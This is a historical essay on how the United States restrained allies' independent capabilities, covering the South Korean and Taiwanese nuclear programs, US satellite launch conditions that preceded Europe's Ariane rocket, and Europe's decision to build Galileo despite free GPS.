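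President Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 with a plan to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. That year a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States extend the same "nuclear umbrella policy" to South Korea as to Japan. The ambassador thought this was absurd, since South Korea already had a defense treaty with the United States and hosted American nuclear weapons. But the scientist's confusion is good evidence that a formal guarantee does little to reassure people who expect the troops to leave.

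Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal. South Korea never built a bomb, but it continued to violate its safeguards obligations into the early 1980s, so the American success of 1976 was less complete than it looked. When Lanoszka wrote in 2018, agreements with the United States still kept South Korea from reprocessing spent nuclear fuel.

### Taiwan's two programs

After China tested its first bomb in 1964, Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, asked President Johnson to attack China's nuclear facilities. Johnson did not, and Taiwan started a weapons program. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) dates the program from 1967 and says it accelerated after 1971, when the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing and Nixon began seeking better relations with the Communist government. In 1974 Washington agreed to Beijing's demand to remove American nuclear weapons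 from Taiwan.

The United States was making Taiwan less secure while asking it to give up nuclear weapons, the obvious remedy. It had a strong reason to insist, because a Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked its new relationship with China. Taiwan depended on American arms and American fuel for its power reactors, and it stopped its weapons program in 1977 under American pressure.

In December 1978 the United States announced that it would end its defense treaty with Taiwan. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act the next year to ease Taiwan's fears, but any nuclear protection was only implicit. In 1982 Washington told Beijing that it would gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan.

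Taiwan briefly restarted its weapons program in 1987. The next year, a senior Taiwanese nuclear official who had been informing the CIA about the program defected, and American officials made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor. The United States no longer had a defense treaty with Taiwan that it could threaten to end, but it could still withhold arms sales and reactor fuel.

### How the United States restrained its allies

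A security guarantee reduces an ally's desire for nuclear weapons. Lanoszka thinks allies judge a guarantee mostly by the conventional forces behind it, since nobody can force a president to honor a treaty. Troops can fight long enough for reinforcements to arrive, and an attack that kills them makes it hard for their government to stay out of the war. Before the First World War, the French general Ferdinand Foch said that France needed only one British soldier, and that he would make sure the man was killed. On this view, withdrawing troops can lead an ally to start a nuclear program even if the treaty doesn't change.

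A *threat to withdraw troops or aid* gives an ally more to lose by pursuing the bomb. Lanoszka objects that these allies wanted nuclear weapons because they feared abandonment, so threatening to abandon them should make them want the weapons more. This is a real difficulty. Gerzhoy's answer, as Miller's review describes it, is that the threat has to come with a promise to stay if the ally complies. Such an offer can work because troops can leave within months while a bomb takes years to build, so an ally that chose the bomb might have neither in the meantime.

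*Control of fuel and suppliers* denies a country the means to build nuclear weapons. Most power reactors use lightly enriched uranium, and in this period American allies bought most of theirs from the United States. A supplier can require inspections, forbid reprocessing or stop deliveries, and a country that gets much of its electricity from reactors can't easily risk losing its fuel. The United States also had to persuade other exporters to hold back. In 1977 Vice President Walter Mondale went to West Germany to try to stop it from supplying nuclear technology to Brazil.

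This method had an unwelcome result in Argentina, which Lanoszka lists as an American treaty ally. In 1973 Argentina turned down a German reactor offer that included advanced enrichment technology and bought a Canadian reactor instead. In 1978 Congress cut off enriched uranium to countries outside the NPT, and Argentina started a secret enrichment program. Monteiro and Debs think the aim was autonomy and fuel for submarines, not a bomb, and the plant enriched uranium to about 20 percent, well short of the 90 percent suitable for weapons. Few other cases pass the test of timing so well, because Argentina had declined enrichment technology before the American denial and built its own afterward.

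*Shared planning or custody* gives an ally some say over weapons it doesn't own. This worked reasonably well for Italy, which wanted status, because hosting missiles made it visibly important to NATO. It suited West Germany less well because the United States could still refuse to fire the weapons. It also depended on continued American interest, as the Multilateral Force showed.

### The dispute over what worked

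In the broadest comparison, Monteiro and Debs examine 31 nuclear programs in 27 countries. They code each program for the adversaries the country feared, its strength relative to them and the nuclear powers on its side, which they identify from past crises and defense treaties. They conclude that security drives the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the only countries to build them either were strong compared with their enemies or had a protector they considered unreliable.

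In their later book, they conclude that a protector can stop a weak ally's nuclear program by threatening to withdraw its protection, because the ally would then be vulnerable to attack before it finished the bomb. A strong ally could carry on alone, so the protector has to offer it more protection instead.

Monteiro and Debs's own figures don't fit this explanation neatly. They rate France at 0.19 of Soviet strength and West Germany at 0.22, yet only France built a bomb. They rate South Korea at 1.65 times the strength of North Korea, but American threats still worked on it. They can answer that North Korea had China and the Soviet Union behind it, which the ratio leaves out, and that France had interests outside Europe that the United States did not share. Both answers are plausible, but they shift much of the explanation from relative strength to how reliable an ally thought its protector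 was, which is much harder to measure.

Miller objects that they cannot explain why West Germany wanted nuclear weapons at all, since it had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever made. He thinks Gerzhoy explains this better by arguing that a threatened ally will not believe any guarantee is strong enough to last forever. Gerzhoy counts 12 of 27 American clients as having explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection, but his detailed evidence comes only from West Germany.

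Lanoszka uses archival studies of West Germany, Japan and South Korea and shorter studies of five other allies. He thinks guarantees are better at preventing a program than threats are at ending one, and that economic and technological dependence gives a protector its best leverage once a program has started. His definition of nuclear activity is wider than Monteiro and Debs's. It includes enrichment or reprocessing without proper safeguards, even if the government has not decided to build a bomb, and so covers Japan, which they leave out of their list.

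The argument about whether American coercion ended West Germany's nuclear program depends partly on how scholars define the program. Monteiro and Debs date it to 1957 and 1958, the years of the project with France and Italy. Gerzhoy's account continues to 1969 and Lanoszka's to 1970. If the program ended in 1958, American threats in the 1960s came too late to end it, although they could have prevented another one. If it lasted until 1969, those threats are among the main possible explanations for its end. Monteiro and Debs accept that American coercion mattered, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a nuclear program.

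Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that a selection effect makes sanctions look weaker than they are. He finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programs but have not halted programs already under way. The countries that were deterred don't appear in the record, and those that started anyway were probably determined enough to endure sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan started before the threat was credible, which may be why pressure could still persuade them to stop.

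According to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterward. Miller found that countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to start one. The decline fits his argument, but the NPT and the end of the Cold War could also explain some of it. Lanoszka adds that American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming Japan and China, so it is debatable how many other governments knew about the pressure.

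There are too few cases for statistics to settle these disputes. Statistical studies of alliances and nuclear programs have produced mixed results, and Lanoszka cites one test that found only a weak relationship. In 1976 South Korea had American troops, American reactor financing and American threats, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Archives can still show what officials in a particular country feared and what they gave up in response. They can also refute sweeping claims, such as that a determined ally always gets the bomb.

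### How many allies built a bomb

The table lists the nine countries with nuclear programs that Monteiro and Debs classify as having a formal defense treaty with the United States. The years also come from Monteiro and Debs, and each period ends when the country acquired a weapon or abandoned the effort.

| Ally | Years | Main response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1945–52 | Built alone | Bomb |
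| France | 1946–60 | Built alone, after considering a joint project | Bomb |
| Pakistan | 1972–90 | Built its own | Bomb |
| West Germany | 1957–58 | Joint project, then shared access through NATO | No bomb |
| Italy | 1957–58 | Joint project, while hosting American weapons | No bomb |
| South Korea | 1959–76 | Secret program with a French supplier | Stopped under American pressure |
| Taiwan | 1967–77, 1987–88 | Secret programs | Stopped twice under American pressure |
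| Australia | 1956–61, 1967–72 | Considered its own bomb | Canceled by a Labor government |
| Iran | 1974–78 | Began a program under the shah | Ended with the revolution |

Three of these nine built a bomb, but the proportion depends on which countries count as allies. Lanoszka does not treat Pakistan or Iran as treaty allies, and excluding them makes it two of seven. Monteiro and Debs also code Israel, South Africa and Sweden as informal American partners. Israel and South Africa built bombs and Sweden didn't, so adding all three to the original nine makes it five of twelve.

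These counts cover only countries that started some kind of nuclear weapons effort. The McMahon Act also denied bomb designs to allies that never tried to build one, and they belong in the count if the question is how allies respond to a refusal. Of the 14 NATO allies the United States had in the 1970s, five had at least considered nuclear weapons and two had built them. West Germany and Italy got a share in American weapons as a substitute, so Washington arguably only partly denied them. Without those two, the group of seven shrinks to five, of which two built the bomb. In none of these counts did a majority build it.

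## 1965 to 1979: restrictions on satellite launches and Europe's Ariane rocket

In the 1960s the United States began to restrict rocket launches for its allies, partly to keep missile technology from spreading and partly to protect a communications business. France had already wanted a European rocket for years when it asked the United States to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite. The United States did refuse to launch it without what *The genesis of Ariane 1*, by Ariane's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, calls a "draconian non-compete clause". That account attributes the Ariane program to the refusal, and many Europeans believe that the American restrictions are why Europe built the rocket.

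### Rockets and the single global network

A communications satellite is most useful in *geostationary orbit*, about 36,000 kilometers above the equator. There it circles the Earth as fast as the Earth turns, so it stays above the same spot and a fixed antenna on the ground can point at it. Getting there takes a much more powerful rocket than reaching a low orbit. The rocket puts the satellite on a long oval path, and another motor fires at the highest point to make the path circular.

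France launched its first Diamant rocket on 26 November 1965 and became the third country to reach orbit by itself. Diamant succeeded in 10 of its 12 flights, according to the French space agency, CNES (2014), but it was too small to put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit. An ally that built such a satellite therefore had to ask the United States to launch it. American officials wrote in a February 1964 position paper, reprinted in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, that their bargaining power "may well be at its peak" while they had a monopoly on the rockets.

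Governments founded Intelsat, an international satellite network, under interim agreements in August 1964. Some writers now propose it as a model for a shared AI project. Its manager was Comsat, an American corporation that Congress had authorized in 1962. Comsat started with 61 percent of the investment, while all the European countries together had 30 percent. Votes were proportional to investment, so Comsat could veto any decision.

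American companies also got most of the work on Intelsat's satellites. Firms in other countries supplied none of the first generation, 3 percent of the second and 6 percent of the third, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970).

Washington wanted a single global network and opposed regional ones, partly because governments could subsidize them and draw customers away from Intelsat, which had to cover its own costs. American officials also worried at first about radio interference, though experience showed that operators could probably avoid it. They also wanted the global network to reflect American political and technological leadership, one of the objectives in the 1964 paper.

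### NSAM 338 and American help for a European rocket

On 15 September 1965, President Johnson approved a policy to protect Intelsat, set out in Bundy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965). The policy barred officials from giving help that would significantly encourage other countries to develop their own communications satellite systems. A government that wanted American satellite or rocket technology had to promise in writing to use it in line with Intelsat's rules.

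The administration softened the policy in July 1967. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) stated that officials "may decline" to share technology if it was critical to a communications satellite capability and the recipient would use it in a way that conflicted with the single global system. The policy covered launches, satellites, rockets, detailed drawings and manufacturing methods, and it applied to both experimental and operational satellites. Officials did not have to accept what an applicant said about its intentions.

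But the United States also offered to help Europe build a rocket. The European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO) was formally established in 1964, after four years of negotiations. Britain had proposed ELDO as a way to use its canceled Blue Streak missile as the first stage of a satellite launcher called Europa. In July 1966 Johnson agreed that keeping ELDO going was in the American interest. Rostow (1966) passed the offer on to the agencies in *U. S. Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)*. It included training, easier export licenses, the use of NASA's test facilities and advice on reaching geostationary orbit. ELDO's members could not use the help for nuclear missiles or for communications satellites outside Intelsat's rules.

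McNamara, still defense secretary, hoped that civilian space work would divert European engineers and money from nuclear weapons. The United States gave less help than it had offered, since NASA avoided ELDO's requests for comments on its studies of a more powerful upper stage. Still, Washington was probably not trying to prevent Europe from having its own rocket, and was more concerned about what the rocket would carry.

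### Symphonie

France and West Germany each had plans for a communications satellite, and in June 1967 they agreed to combine them in a joint program called Symphonie. It would put two satellites over the Atlantic to serve Europe, Africa and parts of the Americas. The two governments split the costs equally and expected to launch the first satellite in late 1969 on Europa II, an improved version of ELDO's rocket.

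They wanted to catch up with American industry, win more of Intelsat's contracts, and strengthen their position in the negotiations over Intelsat's permanent rules, which were due to begin in 1969. The CIA thought the program had already helped with contracts by 1970, because the foreign share of the fourth generation of Intelsat satellites had risen to at least 28 percent.

In 1968 Symphonie's directors asked NASA about launching the satellites. NASA replied in October that it would launch them for a fee if the two sides agreed that the project was experimental. The directors took this as a refusal to launch any later, operational satellites and backed a European rocket, even though it looked more expensive and less certain.

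The Americans had reason to be suspicious. The sponsors called Symphonie purely experimental, but early in 1968 a French official had said it would go into regular service after testing. By 1969 France was asking how Washington would react if it used Symphonie for telephone traffic and television in Africa.

### Launch offers and the space shuttle

The dispute soon became part of a larger negotiation. In October 1969 NASA invited the Europeans to join its plans for the years after the Apollo moon landings, including a reusable space shuttle. NASA's head, Thomas Paine, hoped the Europeans would give up their "trouble-plagued and obsolescent" rocket program. The United States wanted them to pay at least 10 percent of the shuttle's development cost, or about $1 billion. A European rocket would cost roughly the same, and they could not afford both. According to *European Participation in Post-Apollo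 Space Program* (Rogers 1971), the Europeans insisted that if they gave up their own rocket, the United States must promise to launch their regional communications satellites.

American terms changed several times over the next few years.

| Date | American position on launching European communications satellites |
|---|---|
| October 1968 | Would launch Symphonie if it was experimental |
| October 1970 | Would launch a regional system unless Intelsat voted against it, provided that Europe joined the shuttle program |
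| February 1971 | Would launch a regional system only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members voted for it |
| September 1971 | Would launch any system Intelsat favored, and probably any other that the United States had supported; would decide on the rest case by case |
| June 1972 | Would not support a system that also served North Africa and parts of the Middle East |
| October 1972 | Offered launch assurances to all countries |

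The reversal of February 1971 did the most damage. The October 1970 offer had led the Europeans to think they needed only a little more than a third of the votes in Intelsat, but after the reversal they needed two-thirds. Johnson's reply (1971), *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, shows that Comsat had complained in December about launches for regional satellites. American aerospace companies were also pressing for tighter rules.

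That August, officials met with Kissinger to settle the terms. According to NASA's *Items of Interest* (1971), two of them objected that the State Department's proposal amounted to a "blatant U.S. veto". They wanted to sell Europe rockets that it could launch from its own soil for any peaceful purpose. The State Department's negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, answered that neither Comsat nor Senator John Pastore would accept this.

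In *Post-Apollo Space Cooperation with the Europeans and Launch Assurances*, Kissinger then told the State Department to stop making launches depend on a large European contribution to the shuttle. The September letter dropped that requirement and also offered to sell rockets, but only for satellites that met the same conditions. It added that Washington expected to support one system the Europeans had described, which would cause Intelsat "measurable, but not significant" economic harm.

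The White House's *Launch Assurance Policy* (1972) presented the October 1972 policy as offering every country access to launches on equal terms. The Europeans noticed that communications satellites still had to satisfy Intelsat's rules. A French plan to serve Africa could easily fail to meet those rules, and the United States had already objected to the wider coverage area the Europeans wanted.

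### A satellite without a European rocket

No test flight of Europa I put a satellite into orbit. Europa II failed on its first launch in November 1971, and the Europeans canceled it in April 1973, leaving Symphonie without a rocket. Symphonie's sponsors asked the Soviet Union and the United States for a launch. The Soviet Union said it could not launch before 1976, while the United States could offer a launch in 1975.

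Relying on Europa had also made the satellite worse. It had to weigh no more than about 400 pounds, and the designers had reduced its transmitting antennas from three to two. The expected cost of the program had risen from $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million by 1970.

In June 1974, the two sides agreed on a launch. France and West Germany confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if they put it into regular service. An American Delta rocket launched the first satellite on 19 December 1974, according to ArianeGroup's *Symphonie 1 / 1974*, and another launched the second in August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* points out that the contract with NASA allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but not commercial ones, which ended Symphonie's chances of competing with Intelsat.

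### The decision to build Ariane

By then Europe had decided to build another rocket. On 31 July 1973, ministers from ten countries met in Brussels and approved a French design called L3S, which they later renamed Ariane. The French had trouble winning support for it because Britain had argued since 1966 that buying American launches was cheaper, and West Germany had lost interest in a European rocket after the failure of Europa II.

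The ministers reached a deal by giving each of the main countries a project it wanted. France got Ariane; West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly in the American shuttle; and Britain got a satellite for communicating with ships. According to the European Space Agency, this deal was the basis for its creation in 1975.

France paid just over 60 percent of Ariane's development cost, West Germany paid about 20 percent, and the other eight countries shared the rest. Companies in each country received contracts in proportion to what their government paid, according to SpaceDaily's *Thirty five years of Ariane*.

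### Whether American refusal created Ariane

France was pursuing rockets years before NSAM 338. It joined the negotiations for ELDO and then began Diamant in 1962. French leaders wanted independence from the United States in space, as they did in nuclear weapons. They also had economic reasons. Many Europeans worried about a "technology gap" with the United States, and Venditti (2019) argues that Ariane came from the need to pool resources in a market that American companies dominated.

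The United States offered to launch Symphonie in 1968 and later did launch it, so the story that it refused is also inaccurate. The final contract came almost a year after the decision to build Ariane, so it cannot have caused that decision. But France had known the basic condition since 1968, and the arguments over launch assurances gave it little reason to expect a better offer.

André Lebeau, a former head of CNES, thought France could never have got Ariane approved if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. His view carries weight because he was close to the decision, but he also supported the rocket, and his account leaves out the bargaining over Spacelab and the British satellite.

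The Europeans' purchasing rule is better evidence that access mattered. In December 1971 they agreed to prefer European rockets as long as these cost no more than 125 percent of the price of foreign ones. If the United States refused a launch, they would pay whatever the European rocket cost, including its development.

Britain was among the main critics of a European rocket, from which it had little to gain. The Bureau of Intelligence and Research's *European Space Conference Splits on Post-Apollo Cooperation* (1970) reported that the British expected to get American launches in any case and were not interested in a communications satellite outside Intelsat.

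France would very likely have proposed a rocket like Ariane even with unrestricted access to American launches, but it would have had more trouble persuading other European countries to help pay for it. Without the American policy, the proposal probably wouldn't have become a European program, although West Germany might have agreed anyway in exchange for Spacelab.

Japan, by contrast, accepted a similar offer of American rocket technology on terms that excluded guidance and reentry systems, according to the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 306*. Japan also needed US approval to launch satellites for anyone else. It got a working rocket sooner than it could have developed one alone, but it could not compete freely for foreign customers.

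### Why Ariane worked and Europa did not

Britain built the first stage of the Europa rocket, France the second and West Germany the third. Each government looked after its own stage and its own companies, and ELDO had little authority over any of them. By 1970 ELDO had declared all three stages qualified, although the complete rocket had never put anything into orbit.

France alone was in charge of Ariane. CNES managed the program, and the French company Aérospatiale was responsible for making the parts work together. France also agreed to cover cost overruns beyond a set margin, so its partners knew roughly how much they could lose and France had a strong incentive to control costs.

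The design also helped, because the engineers deliberately avoided relying on any technological breakthrough and used what they had learned from Diamant. A more ambitious rocket might have performed better, but another series of failures like Europa's could have ended the program.

Symphonie shows the drawback of sharing work equally. France and West Germany had to divide its contracts evenly, and several times they reassigned work just to keep the balance. Ariane also spread contracts among its members, but France paid for most of the program and so could keep most of the central work together. The smaller partners accepted much less control in return for paying much less.

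This arrangement depended on France needing its partners. France had dropped Italy and West Germany as nuclear partners in 1958, but it had good reasons to stay this time. It could not afford a large rocket alone, and it wanted the other countries as future customers for satellite launches.

### Ariane in the launch market

Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, within the schedule its planners had set in 1973. NASA had given its conditional answer on Symphonie more than 11 years earlier, and in the meantime Europe had no rocket of its own that could launch a geostationary satellite.

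Ariane's managers had to think about customers before the first flight because, according to Via Satellite's *The Birth of Arianespace and Commercial Launch Services*, they needed to order parts for later rockets by early 1978 to avoid a gap in production. This led to Arianespace, a company that sold launches to anyone.

According to Swope and Songer (2024), in *What Can We Learn from Ariane for Future Space Partnerships?*, the Ariane family dominated the commercial launch market for a quarter of a century. Ariane was not always the cheapest rocket, but the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission attributes its success partly to good customer service and a launch site where satellites did not have to wait for military or crewed flights. Ariane also benefited from American mistakes. The United States had planned to launch most satellites on the shuttle, but stopped using it for most commercial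 satellites after the Challenger accident in 1986.

The American company SpaceX later took much of this market. Well-paid US government contracts allowed it to offer commercial launches at about half the price it charged public customers, according to IAI's *Access to Space*. European governments kept paying for their own rocket anyway, and Ariane 6, which 13 countries built together, first flew in July 2024.

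## 1994 to 2026: Europe builds Galileo although GPS was free to use

The US military conceived the Global Positioning System (GPS) in the 1970s and declared it fully operational in 1995. Anyone with a receiver could use its civilian signal for free, and Europeans were already doing so by the 1990s. Washington has never cut Europe off from GPS, but the European Union built its own system, Galileo, at a cost of about €10 billion. Galileo's supporters argued that the US Department of Defense owned GPS and could weaken or withhold the signal without asking any European government.

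### How satellite navigation works

A navigation satellite carries an atomic clock and continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver on the ground works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. But receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second makes each distance wrong by 300 meters. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite to find it. For each satellite *i* it solves

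√((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) = c(tᵢ − b)

where (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light, tᵢ is the measured travel time and b is the receiver's clock error. Galileo's planners wanted 30 satellites so that at least four would be in view from anywhere on Earth, according to the European Commission's *Galileo at a cross-road* (2007).

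The US military could limit other people's use of GPS in two ways. It could jam the civilian signal in a particular region while its own forces kept using an encrypted one. Until May 2000, it also deliberately added errors to the civilian signal everywhere, a practice called *Selective Availability*. This left civilian users with an accuracy of roughly 100 meters, according to *Inside Galileo* by Hein, an engineer who represented Germany in the European Commission's Galileo study groups and took part in the EU's talks with Washington.

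### Europe rejects an American offer

European engineers had studied navigation satellites since the 1980s. In 1994 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a two-stage plan. The first stage, EGNOS, would use ground stations and three relay satellites to correct GPS signals over Europe and warn users of faults. The second would be an independent global system. The European Space Agency (ESA) approved studies of both in October 1995, according to its *The 30-year journey of European satellite navigation* (2025).

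In 1998 the European Commission asked the United States whether they could develop the next generation of satellite navigation together. It thought a joint system would probably be the cheapest option, but it wanted a full European role in controlling the satellites. The Americans refused to share ownership or control, mainly for military reasons. Europe could therefore still use GPS but was denied a share in controlling it. The refusal came four years after Europe had started planning, so it cannot have been the original cause of Galileo.

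The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) describes an American counteroffer. If Europe adopted GPS as the global standard, the United States would consider letting Europeans help modernize it and run its civilian side. It would also consider stating that it intended to keep the signal free, stop degrading it and give notice before any planned withdrawal. Japan had already signed a joint statement recognizing GPS as a global standard. But a statement of intent would have left the decisions to Washington, and Britain had learned in the 1940s that the United States might not keep informal promises.

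The Commission called reliance on foreign systems the "zero option" and rejected it. It wanted Galileo to work alongside GPS but be independent of it, and estimated the cost at €2.2 to €2.9 billion. It argued that Europe should control the systems that its air and sea safety depended on, and that a monopoly supplier might one day start charging. It also wanted European companies to have a good share of a world market that it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005, and said that building the system would support 20,000 jobs. The Commission thought the decision was urgent because a new generation of satellites would soon make GPS even harder to challenge.

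Europe did not accept the offer, but the United States stopped degrading the signal anyway in May 2000. Civilian GPS became much more accurate overnight, which removed the most obvious grievance, though the United States kept the ability to degrade the signal again. Later that year the Commission still called a European constellation "a prerequisite for the EU's independence" in satellite navigation, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service. So poor accuracy was probably never the main reason for Galileo.

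### The Wolfowitz letter

EU transport ministers were due to decide on Galileo in early December 2001. On 1 December Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, wrote to the defense ministers of several European NATO members. The Pentagon was planning a new military GPS signal called M-code, and Wolfowitz warned that some Galileo signals might use the same frequencies, which would make it harder to keep GPS available to allied forces in a crisis while denying satellite navigation to an enemy. He asked the defense ministers to raise the problem with their transport colleagues before the meeting, according to AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001).

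The transport ministers failed to agree, and a summit a week later put off the decision until March. Loyola de Palacio, the transport commissioner, complained that American pressure had increased since the September 11 attacks. French President Jacques Chirac warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned Galileo and other space projects, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*. In a note that appears in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), Commission officials wrote that the letter seemed mainly intended to protect an American monopoly on secure navigation.

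General Richard Myers, chairman of the US joint chiefs of staff, replied that the frequencies were the only American objection. Later events mostly support him, since Washington accepted Galileo once Europe agreed to move the signal. But the United States also had commercial worries. In March 2002 it opposed any European rules that would force people to use Galileo at the expense of GPS manufacturers, according to International Information Programs, a US government service.

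The letter probably caused little of the delay. The European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009) blames long arguments among European governments about military use and private funding. The transport ministers approved the development of Galileo in March 2002, less than four months after the letter. The letter may have helped the project's supporters, who could point to the Pentagon's attempt to influence a European decision. By 2003 an American delegation was telling Italian officials that the United States accepted Galileo "as a reality" but still objected to the overlap, according to an embassy cable published by Scoop.

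### Why the overlap mattered

Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS) would be an encrypted signal for security forces, emergency services and other authorized government users. European officials insisted that it was not military, although armed forces could use it. It was meant to keep working in a crisis, when governments might have shut off other services.

The Pentagon wanted to be able to jam all other navigation signals on a battlefield while its own and allied troops kept using M-code. American officials thought an enemy or a terrorist group might get hold of PRS receivers, so they wanted to be able to jam PRS too. But a jammer floods a range of frequencies with noise and blocks every signal in that range, so if PRS used the same frequencies as M-code, jamming one would jam the other.

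The Commission answered that governments would control the encryption and approve every user. It also said that no country owned the frequencies, and that international rules let Galileo share them as long as it did not disturb GPS. This was correct, but the rules covered accidental interference between two working systems, and the Pentagon was worried about what would happen when it deliberately jammed one of them.

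The overlap would also have protected European governments that feared denial, because the United States could not have jammed PRS during a disagreement with Europe without harming its own forces. But to provide that protection, the United States would have had to give up its ability to jam PRS.

### How the 2004 agreement separated the signals

The engineers solved the problem by spreading the signals differently around the same center frequency, 1,575.42 megahertz (MHz). Multiplying a signal by a rapid square wave, called a *sub-carrier*, moves most of the signal's power away from the center and into two peaks, one on either side. A faster sub-carrier moves the peaks farther apart.

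The *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2011) specifies the sub-carriers, which determine the approximate positions of the peaks.

| Signal | Sub-carrier (MHz) | Main peaks (MHz) |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo's open signal | 1.023 | 1,574.4 and 1,576.4 |
| GPS M-code | 10.23 | 1,565.2 and 1,585.7 |
| Galileo's PRS | 15.345 | 1,560.1 and 1,590.8 |

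M-code's main power extends about 5.1 MHz to either side of each peak, so it falls to almost nothing 15.345 MHz from the center, where PRS is strongest. The edges still overlap slightly, but a jammer can flood the center or the outer frequencies and leave most of M-code's power untouched. Separating the signals by modulation makes it possible to jam civilian signals without affecting M-code, according to Penn State's *Galileo Signals and Services*.

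Secretary of State Colin Powell, de Palacio and the Irish foreign minister, Brian Cowen, signed the agreement on 26 June 2004. The US Department of State's *U.S.-EU Summit* (2004) presented it as protecting the ability of American and NATO forces to wage "navigation warfare". The two sides also agreed on a common civilian signal, so that a single inexpensive receiver could use both systems. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*, Europe promised not to discriminate against American products and to consult Washington before requiring anyone to use a particular system.

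Hein recalls in Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* that the Europeans often left the talks very frustrated. At one stage the two delegations' estimates of interference differed by up to 0.3 decibels, three times the total loss of signal quality they eventually agreed to allow, because they were using different mathematical conventions. Relations between the engineers later improved. In 2005 Hein invited the Americans to an informal week-long workshop in Munich to discuss a better civilian signal, and they accepted the European design after one day.

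Europe gained a secure place in the spectrum and American acceptance of Galileo, but it lost the protection that overlapping signals would have given PRS. The two sides promised not to "unduly disrupt or degrade" civilian signals, except locally in areas of military operations. Each must notify the other before changing its signals and allow three months for security objections. The United States therefore has some influence over the design of a system Europe built to be independent, though Europe has the same rights over GPS. Either side can end the agreement with a year's notice.

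### The failure of private financing

In 2000 the Commission expected Galileo to cost about €3.3 billion and to need no public subsidies after 2006. Private companies would pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites and earn the money back by selling services.

Two groups of companies competed for the Galileo contract until 2005, when they merged and left the EU with only one bidder. Governments then argued over which countries would host the control centers and headquarters, and the companies argued over how to divide the work. Talks stalled in early 2007, and the Commission recommended ending them.

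The companies could not predict how much they would earn from navigation signals while GPS signals were free. They also did not want to be responsible for faults in satellites that the European Space Agency had designed, and nobody had a legal or insurance model for the damage a navigation failure might cause. The auditors concluded that the deal had been unrealistic from the beginning. The Commission had chosen private financing to get political agreement and had never compared it with simply buying the satellites.

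The original budget was also too low. It had no reserve for unexpected costs, although space programs typically need 10 to 40 percent, and it left out security requirements that later added an estimated €120 million. National governments defended their own companies' shares of the work, which caused further delays.

| | Plan in 2000 | Revised plan in 2007 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of development and deployment | €3.3 billion | €5.6 billion | About €10 billion |
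| Public share of that cost | €1.8 billion | All | All |
| Start of service | 2008 | Full deployment by 2013 | Initial service in December 2016 |

Inflation accounts for some of the increase, but not for most of it. Galileo started service nearly nine years late.

When the private financing failed, the Commission argued against abandoning Galileo because Europe would become the only major economy without its own satellite navigation system and would depend on American, Russian or Chinese satellites for vital services. It also cited the €2.5 billion Europe had already committed, though past spending was not a good reason to spend more. The governments decided to fund Galileo entirely from the EU budget.

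### Galileo in service

Europe had to launch a test satellite by 2006 or lose its rights to Galileo's frequencies. The British company Surrey Satellite Technology built one, GIOVE-A, which went into orbit on 28 December 2005 and began transmitting two weeks later. Galileo opened to the public on 15 December 2016, according to LexisNexis.

In July 2019 a fault in ground equipment stopped Galileo's navigation service for about a week. Most users probably noticed little, because their receivers also used GPS. The failure was embarrassing because Galileo was meant to reduce dependence on GPS, but it also supported one of the arguments for building Galileo, that two independent systems could back each other up.

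At the end of August 2026 Galileo had 28 working satellites, enough for the 24 positions in its design and four spares. Four more were in storage waiting for a launch. Since 2023 Galileo has offered a high-accuracy service that can locate a suitable receiver to within about 20 centimeters horizontally and 40 centimeters vertically. Its latest two satellites went up in December 2025 on Ariane 6, a European rocket, so Europe can now replace satellites without asking another country for a launch.

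### Autonomy, industry and the charge of duplication

Europe had both strategic and industrial reasons for building Galileo, and its officials often combined them. In a January 2002 note, the Commission warned that without Galileo Europe would lose its "autonomy in defence" within 20 to 30 years. It also complained that an American company refused to sell the encryption chip for military receivers separately. The company sold only complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price, and the Pentagon said it could not intervene. European manufacturers therefore worried about being denied parts as well as the signal.

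Hein thinks many of the official justifications were mistaken or greatly exaggerated, especially the economic forecasts. Hein considers only two motives sound: ending dependence on GPS and putting Europe among the leaders in an important technology. Hein spent much of a career on Galileo and has an interest in defending it. But the failure of the private financing supports Hein's view of the forecasts, because companies that stood to earn the predicted revenues would not risk their own money.

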